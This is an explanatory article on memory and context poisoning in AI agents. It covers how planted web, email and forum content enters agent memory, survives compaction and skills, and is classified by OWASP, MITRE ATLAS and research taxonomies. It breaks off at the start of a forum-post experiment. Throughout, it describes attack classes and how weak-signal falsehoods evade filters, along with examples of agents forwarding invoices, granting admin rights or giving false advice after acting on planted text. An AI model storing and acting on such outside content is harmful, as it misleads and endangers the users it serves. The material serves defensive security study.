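# Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents: How Injected Content Persists and Shapes Later Decisions

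## How text enters an agent's memory and comes back later

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in the notes an AI agent keeps for later use. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for someone in steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system. A language model alone retains nothing between tasks, so developers give agents a store of notes and documents to reread when new work comes in. Text from a web page, an email or a social post can end up in that store and affect the agent's advice and actions long after the original is gone, and the user may never have seen that text.

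*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user's agent checks their email in the background while they are away. One message, apparently from a colleague, recommends a particular version of some software for an upcoming deployment. The agent saves the recommendation to its memory, but the user never reads the message. Several days later, the user asks the agent to deploy the software, and it picks that version. Nobody had to break into the system or include a command to the agent in the email. If the colleague didn't write the message, or if that version has a known security hole, the user has little chance of tracing the advice back to the email.

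The scenario is invented, but it follows from how such agents work, and Zhang and colleagues reproduced its steps using social posts instead of email. The background check, which developers call a heartbeat, is a scheduled run in which the agent looks through its sources without a request from the user. The group tested the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. In that version, heartbeats ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background was still in the model's context when the user next asked for something.

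### Where an agent keeps text

A model can read only what is in its context window, which holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, and any notes the software has loaded. The window has a size limit, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, describes a research agent that has to read eight review articles totaling about 329,000 tokens. Models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills, even before it reaches the limit.

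A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it ends when the working context resets. Short-term memory is what the agent has in its context window during a session. Long-term memory is stored outside the window and survives the reset. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every session begins with a fresh window, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, two things carry knowledge across sessions: instruction files the user writes and notes Claude writes. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a store of ordinary text files. One file holds durable facts and decisions and loads at the start of a session. Daily notes are kept in separate dated files, most of which reach the model only if the agent searches for them.

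Retrieval brings stored text back into the context window. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) compares the main designs. In a similarity search, the software converts each memory and the new request into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then returns the few memories nearest the request. Other products have a separate model choose the relevant memories, or load the whole store every time. If the whole store is loaded, a planted note reaches the model in every session, whereas a search retrieves it only when the user brings up something related.

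Many agents search document collections in the same way, such as a company's manuals or a database of past cases. Although nobody wrote these documents as the agent's memory, a false passage in them reaches the model by the same route as a false note. Context poisoning is the broader term, which includes poisoning of these collections and of conversation threads and summaries. Memory poisoning is the kind of context poisoning that passes through the agent's own long-term memory.

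When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model write a shorter version and continues from that, a process called compaction. According to He's guide, compaction loses information by design, condensing the user's messages, the agent's replies, tool results and even earlier summaries into one new summary. A lighter technique deletes old tool results and leaves the rest of the transcript alone, so a web page can disappear from the window while the agent's remarks about it remain. Compaction by itself only keeps a session going. But as *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out, every long session goes through it, so text from outside can survive in altered form even in an agent with no memory feature.

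Within an agent's long-term memory, the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates factual memory, which covers what the agent knows, from experiential memory, which covers how it improves. It distinguishes both from the working memory of a single session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory further into facts, such as the user's preferred airline; records of past tasks, such as a note that an upload failed until the agent changed the file format; and procedures, such as the steps for publishing a monthly report, which the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most damaging place for planted content. Their reasoning seems right, because the agent still has to decide what to do with a false fact but may carry out a false step in a procedure routinely.

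All of this reduces to a compact definition. For Dash and colleagues a memory system is a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*): a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns the current context into a change in the store, and a retrieval function *R* that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the two sessions of an attack in nearly the same terms. In the first, the agent receives an input *U*, made up of the user's request and any attached document, and the store becomes

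*S*′ = *S* ∪ *W*(*U*, *S*).

In a later session with a new input *U*′, the model *G* produces its response from that input and whatever comes back from the store:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *S*′)).

The hostile document was part of *U* but is not in *U*′, so it can affect the response *y* only through *S*′. Neither formula distinguishes the parts of *U* that the user wrote from the parts that came from a stranger.

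### What triggers a write

A memory write saves something from the current context to long-term memory. Dash and colleagues identify four ways a write starts, and for each they ask what triggers it and what determines the wording that gets stored.

The simplest way for text to enter memory is through an explicit instruction. OpenClaw's documentation suggests that users tell the agent to remember that they prefer TypeScript, and the agent then writes a note saying so. The instruction both triggers the note and supplies its content. This method is vulnerable because a model may treat a similar sentence in a web page or an email as if the user had said it.

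Agents often write to memory without being asked to in the moment. A standing policy in the system prompt can tell the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, and then any incoming text may prompt a decision about whether to keep it. Dash and colleagues found similarly loose wording in a 2026 version of OpenClaw. Because the model judges what to store, a false statement only has to look useful to be saved. The colleague's email could enter memory this way, because such a policy tells the agent to keep details like the version number for a coming deployment.

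Compaction can also add to long-term memory. Some systems save material there when the context window fills up or a session ends. By default, OpenClaw runs a silent turn before it compacts a conversation, reminding the agent to save important context. A threshold in the software triggers the write, and what gets saved depends on the compaction prompt and on what the model selects. Dash and colleagues note that these prompts typically do not require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

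Finally, an agent can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. *Hermes Agent*, Nous Research's documentation for another open-source agent, calls these procedures skills and says that they load into future sessions. The agent may write a skill after a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a plain success, and it decides for itself whether the task is worth generalising. If outside text added a step to the task, that step may become part of the skill. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions may build on the bad step instead of removing it.

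The trigger for the write distinguishes these cases, regardless of where the text came from. A user who asks the agent to turn the afternoon's work into a skill has given an explicit instruction, even though the result is a procedure. Only an explicit instruction produces what Dash and colleagues call a direct write. In the other cases the model infers what to keep, so a filter that looks for phrases such as "remember this" will find nothing.

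Some products do not fit the scheme neatly. Mem0, a widely used memory package, has a separate program that observes the conversation and extracts facts from it afterwards. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the agent has already taken in any hostile content by the time this program runs. OpenClaw also has a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews short-term material and promotes some of it to the long-term file. Dreaming mostly gives content that was already written another chance to reach long-term memory, rather than giving new content a way in.

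### Why stored text gains trust

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens. Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the model has to learn to respect them, and nothing in its design enforces the difference. Dash and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data that resembles one, and when several sources share a context window, it cannot reliably tell which one a claim came from.

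Summarising makes the second weakness worse because it discards the evidence. Suppose the agent in the opening example first notes that an email, apparently from a colleague named Priya, recommends version 4.2 for Friday's deployment. A later summary shortens this to "Priya recommends version 4.2", and a still later one to "Use version 4.2 for deployments". Each summary is reasonable when space is short, but the final note has no source and reads as a rule for all future deployments.

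The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls these changes attribution removal, status promotion and scope broadening. Its central point is that a claim can survive intact while later steps lose the means to tell an outside observation from a user's preference or an authorised policy. They lack the claim's provenance, a record of where it came from and how it was changed, which cannot be recovered from the final wording. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that consolidation can remove openly malicious wording but keep the part that prompts a later action, so the stored version may look more innocent than the original. Zhang and colleagues observe that a search result tends to come with a reference the user can inspect, whereas something the agent retrieves from memory looks like its own knowledge.

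Compaction can make injected text appear to come from the user. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every one, the software inserted the model-written summary as a user message, so any web page text kept in the summary became part of that message. The strongest models offered some protection because they mostly flagged injected instructions as suspicious when writing the summaries, but they rarely flagged false data. A wrong account number in a landlord's letter is harder to spot than a command addressed to an AI, because it looks just like a correct one.

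It is still disputed how much of this loss of provenance is inevitable. *Compaction Laundering* argues that developers can add a check where a memory manager chooses what to store, whereas a summariser has to process the whole context window and loses provenance by flattening it. Even if the summary loses provenance, the surrounding software can keep a separate record of who wrote what, and some developers have started to do so. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the system now keeps provenance records for memory files and leaves files marked as untrusted out of the context it loads automatically. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that predates these safeguards, so their results do not measure the current design.

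### How memory poisoning differs from its neighbours

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. It ordinarily works within a single session, and the hostile text has to be in the context window each time. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, show the difference memory makes with an email containing the false claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent without memory that acts on the email may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may save the request as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on.

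An injected command is one way to get something into memory, but planted content need not contain any instructions to the agent. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide which states, as if it were common knowledge, that staff re-enter their passwords on a certain outside website to stay connected. The agent may store this as company policy and pass it on to the next employee who asks about the wireless network. To recognise the danger, a filter would need information from outside the text showing that the statement is false.

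Poisoned training data is a different problem from poisoned memory, although the two share some vocabulary, such as "sleeper" attacks. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it can affect everyone who uses the model. The attacker whom Pulipaka and colleagues study has no access to the weights, the system prompt or the memory store, and controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The planted content is then stored in the memory of one user's agent, as an entry that someone could in principle find and delete. Deleting it may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found that the agent can write the planted content into new entries in later sessions.

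Honest errors are harder to distinguish from poisoning because both enter memory through the same process. Fei and colleagues mention a Codex user who reported that a summary had turned the assistant's own plan into something the user had authorised. No attacker was involved. A wrong note in memory is therefore poor evidence of an attack. If Priya had recommended version 4.2 by mistake, the agent's memory would look the same as if a stranger had forged her email. The two cases differ in how the text got to where the agent would read it.

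### From exposure to action

Zhang and colleagues describe the process as a path from exposure to memory to behaviour. Dividing the memory step into writing and retrieval gives four steps: the agent encounters the planted content, writes it to long-term memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. The process can fail at any step. The agent may never save the content, the later task may not trigger its retrieval, or the model may read it and ignore it.

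In a hypothetical example, an agent is exposed to planted content 100 times, and each exposure is followed by one later session on a related task. The agent stores the content in 40 cases, retrieves it in the later session in 30 of those 40, and acts on it in 15 of those 30.

Three rates describe what happened. The write rate is the share of exposures that leave the planted content in memory, here 40%. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which that content returns to the context window, here 30% of all later sessions, or 75% of those that followed a successful write. The later-action rate is the share of cases in which the content changes what the agent says or does afterwards. This rate means little without its denominator, because the same results can be reported as 50% of retrievals, 37.5% of writes or 15% of exposures.

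Planted content affects what an agent does only if the agent stores it, retrieves it later and acts on it. Multiplying the rates for these three steps gives the overall rate (0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.15), provided that each rate is measured only on cases that passed the previous step. Researchers do not always measure them this way, sometimes for good reason. In one part of the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted content only 15 times, too few to show much about the later steps. The group therefore studied retrieval and use on samples of equal size for every model, and calculated the combined rates separately. If a system loads its whole memory at the start of each session, retrieval is automatic and the overall rate depends only on storage and action.

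The literature has no common vocabulary for these stages. Most papers report an "attack success rate" (ASR), but they use the term for different stages of the attack. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests that follows planted content from storage to consequence, labels its version "end-to-end". The table applies several published definitions to the same 100 hypothetical exposures.

| Source | Name of the measure | What counts | Share of | Value in the example |
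|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Planted content is in memory | All test cases | 40% |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Agent later acts on it | Successful writes | 37.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attack success rate | Agent's answer follows the false claim | All responses | 15% |
| Yang and colleagues | Attack success rate | Attack works in the session of exposure | All runs | Not covered by the example |
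| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Planted content returns to the window | All later sessions | 30% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial usage rate | Behaviour reflects the planted content | Retrievals | 50% |
| *MemSecBench* | End-to-end attack success rate | Content is written and later acted on | All cases | 15% |

Papers define "retrieval success rate" as inconsistently as "attack success rate" (ASR). Dash and colleagues use it to measure action, while Yang and colleagues use it to measure retrieval. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of groups of agents that share memories, uses ASR differently again. Its tests count the harmful choices an agent makes when asked fixed questions about which tool suits the current situation. They also track whether a planted item is still active after a quiet period, since an entry can disappear after it is written and before any attempt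 to retrieve it.

The gaps are just as wide in real measurements. In one set of tests on Graphiti, a memory system that stores information as a network of linked facts, Yang and colleagues found at least a fragment of the planted content in memory after 98% of runs. It came back in 33% of later sessions, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% of later tasks. The attack worked at least once in 25% of runs, which is higher than 8% because a run counts as a success even if the attack works in only one of its later tasks.

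## How security taxonomies classify the problem

Security taxonomies are organised lists of the ways a system can fail or be attacked. Security teams use them to know which attacks to look for before anyone has measured how often those attacks work. An attack is usually listed because somebody has demonstrated it or because experts find it plausible. Its entry indicates that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or how much damage it causes.

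An invented example shows how the main schemes differ. A member of a home-networking forum writes that a router called the Tarn 5 will receive security updates for ten years, but the manufacturer promises only two. A user's agent reads the thread during a heartbeat and saves the claim to long-term memory. A month later, the user asks which router to buy, and the agent recommends the Tarn 5 because of its ten years of updates. The post contains no instructions, and its wording doesn't reveal whether its author works for the manufacturer or just got the number wrong.

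### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its top-ten lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. According to an OWASP press release (2025), the list took more than a year to produce and drew on over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology vendors. It reflects what those contributors consider important, not a count of incidents.

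Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes ASI06 in *Agentic Security* as adversaries poisoning document collections, memory or context windows. They may aim to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden or risky behaviour, and the effects can reach later sessions or other agents. The Tarn 5 post counts as planting false knowledge if its author meant to deceive. In a release-candidate chart in the same slides, the category is titled "Memory & Context Injection". The final title suits the example better, since "injection" usually suggests a hidden command.

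The category is broad. The developer Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes poisoning within one conversation, poisoning that returns when a user reopens an old conversation, and poisoning through stored tool results. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, adds slow drift, in which many small falsehoods shift what an agent has stored, and the spread of bad memories between cooperating agents. Its examples include "cross-tenant vector bleed", where a similarity search returns one customer's content to another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, in which planted text altered the facts and instructions in long-term memory and produced wrong answers weeks later.

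These cases have persistence in common. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry makes that argument using MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a software project, the agent found missing packages, and the developer approved their installation. Hostile content from the project then reached the agent's memory, global configuration and system prompt, and could influence the agent in unrelated projects and after a reboot. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing user memories from the system prompt.

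MemoryTrap and the Tarn 5 post belong to the same category, but a defence against one may not work against the other. Vetting software packages would help against MemoryTrap but not against the forum post, which requires only that an agent read forums and keep notes.

ASI06 builds on an earlier, longer list. The December version of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, the first of which is memory poisoning (T1). When it launched the Top 10, OWASP (2025) reported that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and others already referred to this earlier work or had built it into products.

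T1 covers the introduction of "malicious or false data" into short-term or long-term memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent treats charter flights as free. In another, a wrong refund policy enters a memory that several customer-service agents share. T1 also includes attacks that exploit what an agent forgets. In a third scenario, the attacker plants nothing false but spreads attempts to gain administrator access over several sessions, so that an agent with limited memory never connects them.

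The nearest match to the Tarn 5 is an example under a different threat, T5, which OWASP calls cascading hallucination attacks. An attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses, and the details build up in its long-term memory and logs until the misinformation spreads through later conversations. OWASP puts T1 and T5 under the same heading, for agents that rely on stored memory to make decisions. T1 seems to emphasize the corrupted store and T5 the way an agent repeats and builds on a falsehood, so the forum post could go under either.

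The earlier list mostly leaves document collections, which it calls retrieval-augmented generation, to OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. ASI06 covers them alongside memory. This is probably more useful for developers, since the agent may give the same wrong advice whether the claim about the Tarn 5 is in its notes or in a folder of saved web pages.

The list of recommended controls also grew. For T1, OWASP advises developers to validate content, isolate sessions, authenticate access to memory, watch for anomalies, clean the store regularly and keep snapshots to undo damage. ASI06 has nine controls, all of which Velida quotes. The last column of the table shows what each would do about the Tarn 5.

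| ASI06 control | What it requires | Likely effect on the false router claim |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data protection | Encryption and minimum access rights | None, because the agent writes the note with its normal access |
| Content validation | A scan of new memories and model outputs for malicious or sensitive content | Little, unless the scan also checks facts |
| Memory segmentation | Separation of users' sessions and subject areas | Keeps the claim from reaching other users |
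| Access and retention | Authenticated, curated sources only, and limits on how long data stays | Blocks the claim, but also shuts out open forums |
| Provenance and anomalies | A recorded source for each item, and detection of suspicious updates | Lets someone trace the claim to one post |
| No self-reinforcing memory | No automatic return of the agent's own output to trusted memory | Stops the agent's advice from becoming further evidence for the claim |
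| Resilience and verification | Adversarial tests, rollback, and human review of high-risk actions | Helps remove the note once someone notices the error |
| Expiry of unverified memory | Deletion of unconfirmed items after a time | Works if the note expires before the user asks |
| Retrieval weighted by trust | Two signs of reliability before high-impact memories come back | Holds the claim back if buying a router counts as high impact |

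Controls that look for hostile wording are least effective against plausible falsehoods. Tracking where an item came from, how old it is and who has confirmed it works just as well on a plausible falsehood as on a command. It also takes more effort, because someone has to confirm the items, and most of what an agent saves is too trivial to be worth a person's time.

Velida's own project follows the list only loosely. It is an agent that answers questions about personal health data, and it saves every user message and reply without scanning them. Velida proposes scanning for a few suspicious phrases and for signs of private data, such as references to credit cards, but this scan would not catch the claim about the Tarn 5. Each saved message includes a time, a role (user or assistant) and the names of any tools the agent called. If such an agent also browsed the web, the record would show that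 it had used a browser but not which page it had read.

The project saves only the agent's summary of a tool result. Velida considers this a protection, and it does keep hostile text from entering the database word for word, but a summary can still repeat a false claim and drop its source. Velida partly concedes this, noting that the agent's earlier answers return to its context when a user reopens a conversation.

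OWASP's list for language-model applications treats memory less directly. The 2026 edition, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has no category with memory in its title. Prompt injection stays in first place. Data and model poisoning, misinformation, hidden context exposure, and vector and embedding weaknesses each cover part of the problem. In the 2025 edition, which Sotiropoulos summarises, data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a model or to build its embeddings, the numerical codes used for similarity search. Misinformation means false but credible output that misleads a user. The Tarn 5 example would count as misinformation once the agent had given its advice, but that category doesn't cover the month the claim was stored in memory.

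OWASP refers readers to other guides for general attacks on machine learning, including the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. OWASP treats agents as a separate case, partly because they have memory. It says that poisoning an agent's memory goes beyond the "static" poisoning of training data because it happens while the agent is running.

### MITRE ATLAS

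MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Unlike OWASP's Top 10, which lists risks, ATLAS lists techniques, the actions an adversary takes. Its entry for this problem is AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning. The security firm Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the entry, reports that their collaboration added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in a single update.

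MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating the context used by an agent's language model to cause a lasting change in its answers or actions. An adversary can do this by prompting the model to save instructions or preferences to memory, or by entering a prompt in a thread whose earlier messages the model rereads. MITRE's ATLAS classifies each method as a sub-technique.

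The first, MITRE's *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), covers changes that carry over to future chat sessions. The adversary uses prompt injection to store a memory, either directly, by entering text as a user would, or indirectly, through content that the model reads. The memory may hold harmful instructions, such as to leak private conversations. It may also "promote the adversary's hidden agenda", for example by manipulating the user. The effect of the Tarn 5 post fits this description, because a manufacturer that wants to sell routers has such an agenda. The method does not fit, because an ordinary statement about a product is not a prompt injection.

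The second sub-technique, which MITRE calls *Thread* (AML.T0080.001), covers malicious instructions that stay active for the rest of a chat thread, which may run over several sessions. These instructions need no separate memory store. Larger context windows let them last longer, and in a service with shared threads they may affect several users. This label would suit the early OpenClaw setup that Zhang and colleagues tested, where heartbeats ran in the user's own session. An agent there could have repeated the router claim an hour after reading it, without saving it to long-term memory.

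A separate MITRE technique, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), comes closer to describing the post itself. It covers content that an adversary places where an agent's tools will retrieve it, including false or misleading information as well as injected instructions. The definition first refers to content on "a victim's system", which would include a company's internal wiki, but a public forum only if read broadly. The next sentence of the definition is broader and mentions any location from which a service connected to the agent takes in documents.

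A deliberate post that contains no commands therefore doesn't fully fit either AML.T0099 or the Memory sub-technique. AML.T0099 covers misleading content but was written with the victim's own systems in mind. The Memory sub-technique covers the lasting effect but assumes an injected prompt. An analyst could use both codes and explain the gap in a note.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes a real campaign with a similar commercial aim. Companies hid instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button sent the instructions to the user's assistant, telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft classified this as both AML.T0051, the ATLAS code for prompt injection, and AML.T0080. The two codes describe the event well because AML.T0051 covers how the instructions reached the assistant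 and AML.T0080 covers what remained afterwards. The Tarn 5 case has no prompt injection, so AML.T0051 does not apply to it.

ATLAS offers less guidance on controls for this technique. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists one mitigation for the Memory sub-technique and gives the sub-technique's maturity as "demonstrated". That rating means someone has made the attack work, but it does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

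### Why an attack works and how it is worded

OWASP classifies memory poisoning by risk, and MITRE classifies it by technique. Dash and colleagues start with the agent's four kinds of memory write and look for the weaknesses that expose each kind to attack. They find nine: two in the model, two in the prompts that govern memory and five in the surrounding software.

| Level | Weakness | Writes it leaves open |
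|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Cannot reliably tell which source a claim came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | Vague rules about what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Summaries that do not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | No check between the decision to save and the store | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
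| System | One context window for all sources | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| System | Outside text can affect when compaction happens | Compaction |
| System | No check on new skills | Finished task turned into a skill |
| System | Later revisions reinforce a bad step in a skill | Finished task turned into a skill |

The levels matter because different people can fix the weaknesses at each one. A developer can quickly rewrite a vague memory rule and can use ordinary programming to add a check before the memory store. The developer can't fix the two weaknesses in the model, but can work around them by separating sources in software, as Dash and colleagues recommend.

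The exact count of nine weaknesses is not very important, since a different choice of products could have produced seven or twelve. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the missing check on new skills has the same structure as the missing check on other writes, but they list it separately because a skill controls future actions directly. The last weakness applies only to agents that revise their own skills, such as Hermes.

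From these weaknesses they derive six classes of attack, which differ in what the outside content does to get itself stored.

| Attack class | What the content does | Kind of write | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Tells the agent to save something | Explicit instruction | Strong |
| Conditional command insertion | Leaves an instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | Explicit instruction | Strong |
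| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repeats a message so that a summary treats it as important | Compaction | Strong |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | States a falsehood as ordinary knowledge | Standing policy | Weak |
| False precedent insertion | Presents an invented record of a past success | Standing policy | Weak |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Adds a step to a task that the agent then turns into a skill | Finished task turned into a skill | Weak |

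The Tarn 5 post is a policy-conformant fact because it gives a detail that would matter to someone buying a router. Dash and colleagues trace this class to three of the nine weaknesses: the model loses track of the source, the rule about what to save is vague, and nothing checks the note before it is saved to memory.

The last column of the table is the most useful part of this taxonomy in practice. Strong-signal content carries a pattern that a classifier could find in the raw text, such as an order to remember something. Weak-signal content has no such pattern, and Dash and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable in meaning from legitimate content. They tested four prompt-injection filters as supplied, and all four caught less weak-signal content than strong-signal content. Signal strength describes how visible an attack is, not how well it works. In their tests, plausible facts seldom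 got into OpenClaw's memory but often got into that of Hermes, which saves more freely.

Their strong-signal label for salience-driven compaction poisoning is hard to accept for social content, because the repetition can consist of paraphrases spread over several sources. Suppose five members of the forum each say in their own words that the Tarn 5 gets ten years of updates. None of the posts contains a command, and each would look ordinary to a filter that checked them one at a time. A filter could detect the repetition only by comparing the posts, and even then, five customers who had read the same mistaken review would produce the same pattern.

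The formal definition has a related difficulty. Dash and colleagues write an attack as a triple of the hostile content, the kind of write it uses, and a target instruction *t* that the attacker wants in memory:

*P* = (*x*<sub>adv</sub>, *C*<sub>i</sub>, *t*).

The attack succeeds if the store afterwards contains *t* or a paraphrase of it. In the tests, another language model judges whether the saved note and the target amount to the same directive for behaviour. This is straightforward when the target is an instruction to skip a security step. But a note that the Tarn 5 gets ten years of updates becomes a directive only when a user asks about routers, so a strict judge might record the write as a failure even though the manufacturer got what it wanted.

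Their scope is also narrower than OWASP's. They consider an outsider who cannot access the memory store directly, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning, and they exclude memory shared by several users. This scope fits the forum case but leaves out OWASP's customer-service scenario, where one person's false refund policy reaches everyone else's agent.

### One event in several categories

Separating the stages of the event removes some of the disagreement between these schemes. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives an example. A help-desk agent is investigating a login problem for a user named Bob and finds a log entry, from a forged address, stating that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent accepts the entry as true, which breaks what the framework calls source authorization. It then plans to give Bob administrator access instead of diagnosing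 the login problem, which breaks task alignment. It saves the note "Bob has admin", and in a later session it trusts Bob's requests more because of that note.

The framework describes memory poisoning as a cascade. Writing the bad entry violates data isolation, the rule that keeps untrusted content away from protected data, and acting on the entry later violates source authorization. This helps locate where a safeguard should have worked. But the framework defines memory poisoning by its effect on authorization decisions, which determine what someone may do. Recommending the Tarn 5 router doesn't authorise anything, so it falls outside the definition even though the same steps led to it.

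*MemSecBench* avoids forcing a choice by labelling each case separately for the harm, the content's entry point, the type of memory and the mechanism. In the Tarn 5 example, the entry point would be a forum post, and the memory type would depend on what the agent wrote. A note that the user prefers the Tarn 5 belongs to profile memory, while a record that the agent read about it on Tuesday belongs to trajectory memory, the benchmark's term for a log of past events. The distinction matters because the profile note records a stranger's claim as the user's own preference. The entry-point label doesn't indicate whether the source is trustworthy.

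The table puts the Tarn 5 post through the main schemes. The third column assumes that the author lied on purpose.

| Scheme | Where the post belongs | How well it covers a deliberate falsehood with no command |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | ASI06 | Well, since planting false knowledge is part of the category |
| OWASP's earlier threat list | T1 or T5 | Well, though the two overlap |
| OWASP's 2026 language-model list | Misinformation, once the agent gives its advice | Partly, because no category follows the claim through memory |
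| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0080.000, perhaps with AML.T0099 | Partly, because the memory entry assumes prompt injection |
| Dash and colleagues | Policy-conformant fact injection | Well, with a warning that filters may miss it |
| *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* | Outside its definition of memory poisoning | Poorly, unless the falsehood concerns someone's permissions |

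Even within one scheme, the same event can fit several categories. If the user trusts the agent's confident advice and buys the router, OWASP's ninth category, human-agent trust exploitation, also applies. Sotiropoulos illustrates that category with a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant, influenced by a poisoned memory, vouched for it. The earlier list has a tool misuse scenario that also begins with false information in memory. An organisation tallying incidents by category could count such a case once, twice or three times, so totals from different schemes cannot be compared.

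OWASP, MITRE, and Dash and colleagues agree that the core of the problem is outside content that persists and influences what the agent does later. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same specialists contributed to several of the schemes and may only be agreeing with one another. Zenity helped write MITRE's ATLAS entries, and its chief technology officer sits on the expert review board for OWASP's agent project. NIST's lead on adversarial AI and two members of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find faults, also sit on the board. OWASP also acknowledges NIST's work as a source for its earlier list.

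Honest mistakes get much less attention. ASI06, the ATLAS techniques, and Dash and colleagues' definition all assume an attacker, so none would apply if the forum member had misremembered the update period. T5 comes closest, because OWASP's explanation of cascading hallucinations includes errors that an agent makes and then reinforces through memory. In this case, though, a person would have made the error and the agent would have reported it accurately.

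A security team has reason to count only deliberate injections as poisoning, because it has to choose which incidents to investigate and can't investigate every wrong statement on the internet. That distinction is less useful to the agent's developer, because the software cannot determine the author's motives and the user ends up with the wrong router either way. Dash and colleagues suggest judging a memory by what the agent has permission to store and act on. That would stop a note granting Bob administrator rights, but not a false claim about a product, since a shopping agent needs to store facts about products. For the Tarn 5, it would be more useful to keep the forum's name attached to the note and require a second source before the agent bases a purchase on it.

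## Controlled experiments with social posts

A second source is a useful check only if it is independent of the first, and five forum accounts that agree may belong to one person. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such agreement sways an agent and whether claims the agent reads on a forum persist into later sessions. The false posts they used looked like ordinary advice and contained no commands to the agent.

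### How an unseen post enters the conversation

In the January version of OpenClaw, the software started each heartbeat by sending the model a prompt on a timer, which the model processed much like a user message. The prompt told the agent to follow a checklist file. If the checklist included a social feed, the agent opened it and the posts entered the session as tool results. The chat window showed neither the prompt nor the posts. When the agent concluded that nothing needed attention, it replied with a fixed code that the software kept out of the chat, so the user saw nothing even though the posts were still in the shared session.

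An agent that knows what the user has been working on can better judge which news is worth an interruption, which was the reason for this design. Zhang and colleagues accept this reasoning and describe the risk as a side effect of a reasonable product decision.

The same thing could happen with anything a heartbeat reads. The researchers compared six kinds of source, including email, workplace chat, news feeds and calendar invitations, and rated each on factors such as how often agents read it and how easily an attacker could plant something there. These ratings are worst-case judgements, not measurements. They rated the possible harm from email higher than from social posts, but an attacker has to send an email to a particular person. They chose a social site for the experiments because a post is easy to make, reaches any agent that browses there, and sits in a feed that the user will probably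 never read.

### The test site and the nine cases

The group built MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and claimed over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. Testing on a live site would have exposed other people's agents to false posts, and those agents' activity would have interfered with the results. MissClaw reuses Moltbook's open-source code, so agents browse, comment and vote through the same interface. Each run used a new community with no posts or votes from earlier runs.

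Five OpenClaw agents took part, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They had the same tools and settings and differed only in persona, a text file describing the agent's character as bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical.

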